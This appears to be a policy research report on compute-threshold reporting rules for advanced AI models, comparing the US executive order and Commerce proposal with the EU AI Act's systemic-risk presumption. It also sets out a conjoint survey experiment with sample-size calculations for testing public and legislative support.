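The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to tell the government how they trained and protected their models and who held the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Developers also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters even if they hadn't used them to train a model. A cluster counted as large if it could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, it would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, so the government could learn who was able to pass the threshold before anyone had passed it.

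The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed known developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting system that September. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a developer would email the bureau every quarter if it planned a training run above the threshold within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. A developer that reported a run in April 2025 and never trained another large model would have had to email every quarter until January 2027 to confirm it had nothing to report.

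The bureau estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and require 5,000 hours of work a year in total. If 15 companies split that work, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time. Even at $200 an hour, each company would spend about $67,000 a year, compared with $139 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example.

The proposal did not exempt small firms. Officials certified that it would not significantly affect them, because businesses that officially count as small, with annual revenue of $47 million or less, rarely have access to so much computing. That may not be true of startups with rich investors. Birch, the hypothetical company with revenue of $20 million and a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would be a small business and would still have to report.

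The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on how often developers should report, how it should store what it called "extremely sensitive" information, and where the thresholds should be. It had little choice about confidentiality because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The Act also shaped the official justification, in which the bureau argued that the government had to know whether military suppliers could get reliable models. Its announcement said the rule would "foster innovation" while guarding against abuse.

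Trump revoked the order before the bureau had issued a final rule. The revocation is weak evidence that he objected to reporting, because the order also covered other subjects, such as gene synthesis and the labelling of AI-generated images. The FRONTIER Act still uses the order's number.

### The European presumption and the route out

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The presumption is rebuttable, like the one in the invented rule.

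Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer that learns on 1 March, for example, that a planned model will pass the threshold must notify the Commission by 15 March. It may attach evidence that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts the evidence on 1 July, the duties end that day. If it rejects the evidence, the duties have applied since the model passed the threshold, so the developer gains no time by contesting the classification.

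Below 10²⁵ operations the default is reversed, and a model has no systemic-risk duties until the European Commission designates it. The Commission can do so based on the model's capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can use. A developer that disagrees must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The EU therefore uses both defaults from the first table of the invented rule, one on each side of the threshold.

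Developers must notify the Commission early because they can tell early whether the rule will apply to their model. They set aside the computing power before training starts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the act's explanatory text.

Companies have had little time to react to enforcement. The Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later that month it sent out requests for information, which do not mean that a company has broken the law. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

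### How the EU arrived at 10²⁵

EU negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations before settling on 10²⁵, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. The highest was 100,000 times the lowest. If 10²⁶ operations cost $139 million, 10²¹ would cost about $1,400 at the same rate, so the lowest threshold would have covered models that a student could afford to train.

The fiercest dispute was about whether to have binding rules at all. At a meeting on 9 November 2023, Germany, France and Italy opposed regulating foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes their opposition to pressure from national AI companies, and says Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral feared excessive regulation. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the three governments then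 circulated a paper asking for a code of conduct instead of rules.

The final December 2023 deal kept binding duties. A threshold near the top of the range may have made those duties easier to accept by sparing smaller European developers, but negotiators settled many other points in the same deal.

After a public consultation, the Commission raised a second compute threshold, which it uses to decide which models count as general-purpose, a category with lighter duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) shows that the draft guidelines proposed 10²² operations. The final version uses 10²³. Objections from the companies, researchers and campaigners consulted may have caused the tenfold increase, although officials also took advice from member states and their own experts.

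### Do firms object to the default or to the duty?

In 2023, the companies and governments that wanted a code of conduct objected to the duty itself, so a better procedure for contesting which models were covered would not have satisfied them. A threshold high enough to exempt their own models might have.

After the act became law, lobbyists turned to its settings. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute "as an imperfect quantitative proxy indicator for now" and asks for an alternative test of who is covered, based on what a model can do. This change would leave the automatic presumption largely unchanged.

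So companies seem to object more to the duty, but the two episodes are hard to compare because the duties were fixed by 2025, and companies had nothing to gain from opposing them in comments on guidelines. Counting how many developers contest their classification wouldn't settle the question either, because a company may contest its classification to escape a duty it dislikes.

A researcher could get a clearer answer by asking companies to choose between two rules. The first covers every model above the threshold automatically but requires only a short report. The second covers a model only after an agency names it, but then requires tests, audits and incident reports. Companies that mainly dislike being covered by default would choose the second rule, and those that mainly dislike the duties a rule imposes would choose the first.

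### What a compute threshold misses

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. Heim later worked with Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) on a study for the Commission's research service, *Training Compute Thresholds*. They still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release, but warn that its link with capability has weakened.

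One reason is the steady improvement in algorithms. Another is distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a large one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, uses another 10²⁴ to generate worked answers with it, and trains a small model on those answers with 4 × 10²⁴. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the computing used to generate such synthetic data counts toward the small model's total, which is then 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU threshold. If the large model's training counted too, the total would be 30 times the threshold.

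Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it use more computing on each question. A model that uses 100 times as much computing per answer may solve problems it used to fail, while the amount of computing used to train it stays the same.

The number of operations in a training run depends on the counting convention. Training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. The American proposal counted this as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would record a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations as 0.6 × 10²⁶ and conclude that it did not have to report the run.

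These weaknesses can reduce support for a rule both among people who want protection from dangerous AI and among those who worry about the burden on companies. The first group may see a loophole, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047, while the second may find the threshold arbitrary. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, criticises the EU thresholds as a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a product works.

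The criticism that compute is a rough measure should do less damage to a reporting rule than to a rule with heavier duties. If a reporting rule covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer loses a few hundred hours of staff time. If the EU's act covers one by mistake, the developer must also test the model, reduce its risks and secure it. Sponsors of a reporting rule can admit that the measure is rough and argue that the reports will help the government find a better one. They can't argue this about dangerous models below the threshold, because the government would receive no reports on them.

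More accurate measures could be harder to accept for other reasons. The number of users is easy for voters to understand, but a developer doesn't know it before release. Erben and colleagues recommend setting the compute threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A rule that covers about 20 models is also far easier to understand than one set at 10²⁶ operations. To keep the number near 20, however, officials would have to raise the threshold as developers used more computing, and companies would be less sure which of their future models it would cover.

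### Predictions for the invented rule

The table lists the predicted effects of changing the invented rule one setting at a time. It also includes a row on confidentiality, which the invented rule left open. "Direct" means the evidence concerns AI rules, even if it comes from one poll or a few bills.

| Change | Public support | Legislative acceptance | Evidence on the public | Evidence on legislators |
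|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | Little change if people see only the number | Lower | Analogical | Direct, a few bills |
| Remove the exemption for small firms | Slightly lower | Lower | Analogical | Direct, a few bills |
| Cover a model only once the agency names it | Little change | Slightly higher | Absent | Direct, one law |
| Require one report per training run instead of one a quarter | Little change | Slightly higher | Absent | Absent |
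| Publish the reports instead of keeping them confidential | Higher | Lower | Direct, one poll | Absent |
| Replace the agency with a private auditor | Slightly lower | Unclear | Direct, but on related questions | Direct, one bill |
| Replace the fine with publication of the late filer's name | Lower | Higher | Direct, but on liability | Direct, one bill |
| Remove the five-year limit | Little change | Lower | Absent | Analogical |
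| Let the agency change the threshold | Little change | Lower in the United States | Absent | Direct, conflicting |

The prediction about the threshold is based on the wealth-tax experiment and depends on respondents seeing both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as high enough to spare ordinary businesses. It could be wrong if respondents who care most about safety learned how many developers each threshold covers.

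Exempting small firms is probably the concession that would weaken a reporting rule least, since almost no small firm crosses 10²⁶ operations. But the few that do, like Birch, may have models as powerful as those of much larger rivals. A sponsor could keep these firms covered by requiring a shorter report from small firms, much as California did with its basic duties.

The experiments on organ donation and saving are a poor guide to how voters would judge the default, because they concerned people's own bodies and money. Few people are likely to feel coerced on behalf of an AI developer. Legislators may care more, and a way out of the default gives hesitant members a concession to show local companies. The EU's law included one when it passed, though nobody can tell how many votes that added.

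We found no evidence on reporting frequency in the American proposal beyond the bureau's reasoning that quarterly notices would be timely and easy to plan for. Most voters would probably notice only that developers must report. The frequency would matter more to developers, especially those that train one large model every two years and would have to file eight quarterly notices in that time.

Voters and companies are more likely to disagree about confidentiality. In the AI Policy Institute's California poll, twice as many voters wanted to forbid companies to redact their public safety protocols as wanted to allow it. The question covered documents that the bill already made public, so voters may be more tolerant of secrecy in reports to a government. Drafters could copy the EU's compromise, in which officials publish the names of covered models but protect trade secrets.

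The best evidence on who should oversee the rules is a small preference for rules developed by governments, but that finding did not concern enforcement. The evidence on penalties is slightly better, because most voters in the California poll wanted developers to be liable for catastrophic harm. A late report is a much smaller matter, and respondents might think a fine of 3 per cent of turnover is excessive for it. Alder, the hypothetical company with revenue of $20 billion, could be fined up to $600 million in the EU but at most $1 million under California's SB 53.

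California's legislature took the power to change the threshold away from the attorney general, while EU lawmakers gave it to the Commission. The European Parliament or the member states can block a change, which limits the risk to lawmakers of giving the Commission this power. American drafters could offer a similar veto or rely on the five-year limit.

### Designing the missing experiment

A conjoint experiment could test all of these predictions about the public at once. The levels below come mostly from real laws and proposals.

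| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations; 10²⁶ operations |
| Small firms | Covered; exempt below $47 million in annual revenue; exempt below $500 million |
| Default | Covered unless the developer shows that the model poses little risk; covered only once the agency names the model |
| Frequency | Every quarter; once per training run |
| Access to reports | Government only; public summary |
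| Overseer | Government agency; private auditor |
| Maximum penalty | Publication of the company's name; $1 million; 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Duration | Five years; no end date |
| Who may change the threshold | Legislature; agency |

These levels combine into 1,152 rules. Every respondent would read the same short text on the purpose of reporting, with one argument for it and one against, and then judge nine random pairs of rules. The researchers would vary the order of the settings between respondents.

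A random half of the sample would also see a current estimate of how many developers the threshold covers, to check whether the unfamiliar number hides people's views on coverage.

Because these choices don't measure support, the researchers should also ask separately whether respondents would vote for each rule if the alternative were no reporting rule. The share who answer yes should be the main outcome, because it measures support against a stated alternative. Another version of the question could name an existing disclosure law as the alternative.

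### How many people the experiment needs

The experiment should be able to detect a difference of three percentage points, about as large as the preference for rules developed by governments. In a simple survey that shows one version of a rule to each of two groups, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

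Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the levels of support in the two groups. The first *z* is 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The second is 0.84, which gives the survey an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If support is 50 per cent in one group and 53 per cent in the other,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.2500 + 0.2491)}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}350$$

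That is roughly 4,400 people per group, or 8,800 in total. A survey of 1,000 people per group could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. Testing all nine settings in separate surveys would be very expensive because it would take 88,000 people, with 8,800 for each of the seven settings with two levels and 13,200 for each of the two with three levels.

A conjoint experiment needs about the same number of judgements at each level, but each person supplies 18 by judging nine pairs of rules. A setting with two levels needs 8,800 judgements, or about 490 people, and one with three levels needs 13,200, or about 730 people. The same judgements can be used to study the other eight settings, because each rule includes a level for all nine settings.

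These figures are minimums because, if respondents differ in how they react to a setting, 18 answers from one person give less information than one answer from each of 18 people. In the extreme case, every respondent would decide solely on the exemption for small firms, with about half in favour and half against. Each respondent's later answers would then add nothing to the first few, and the experiment would need nearly as many people as the two-group survey. If only one person in ten decided that way and the rest answered in no consistent pattern, about 1,300 people would be enough.

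A sample of 3,000 would therefore leave a reasonable margin for detecting the main effects. It would be less reliable for testing whether the threshold's effect differs between the half of respondents who see the number of developers and the half who don't. Detecting a three-point difference between those two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a three-point effect in the whole sample.

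Researchers could ask legislators the same questions but would struggle to recruit enough of them. The survey of state legislators by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff had 129 respondents. If that many legislators made 18 judgements each, the smallest detectable difference would be about six points at best, or about ten if one in ten legislators based their judgements on a single setting. Such an experiment could confirm that legislators strongly prefer a small-firm exemption, but it would probably miss a preference as small as three points.
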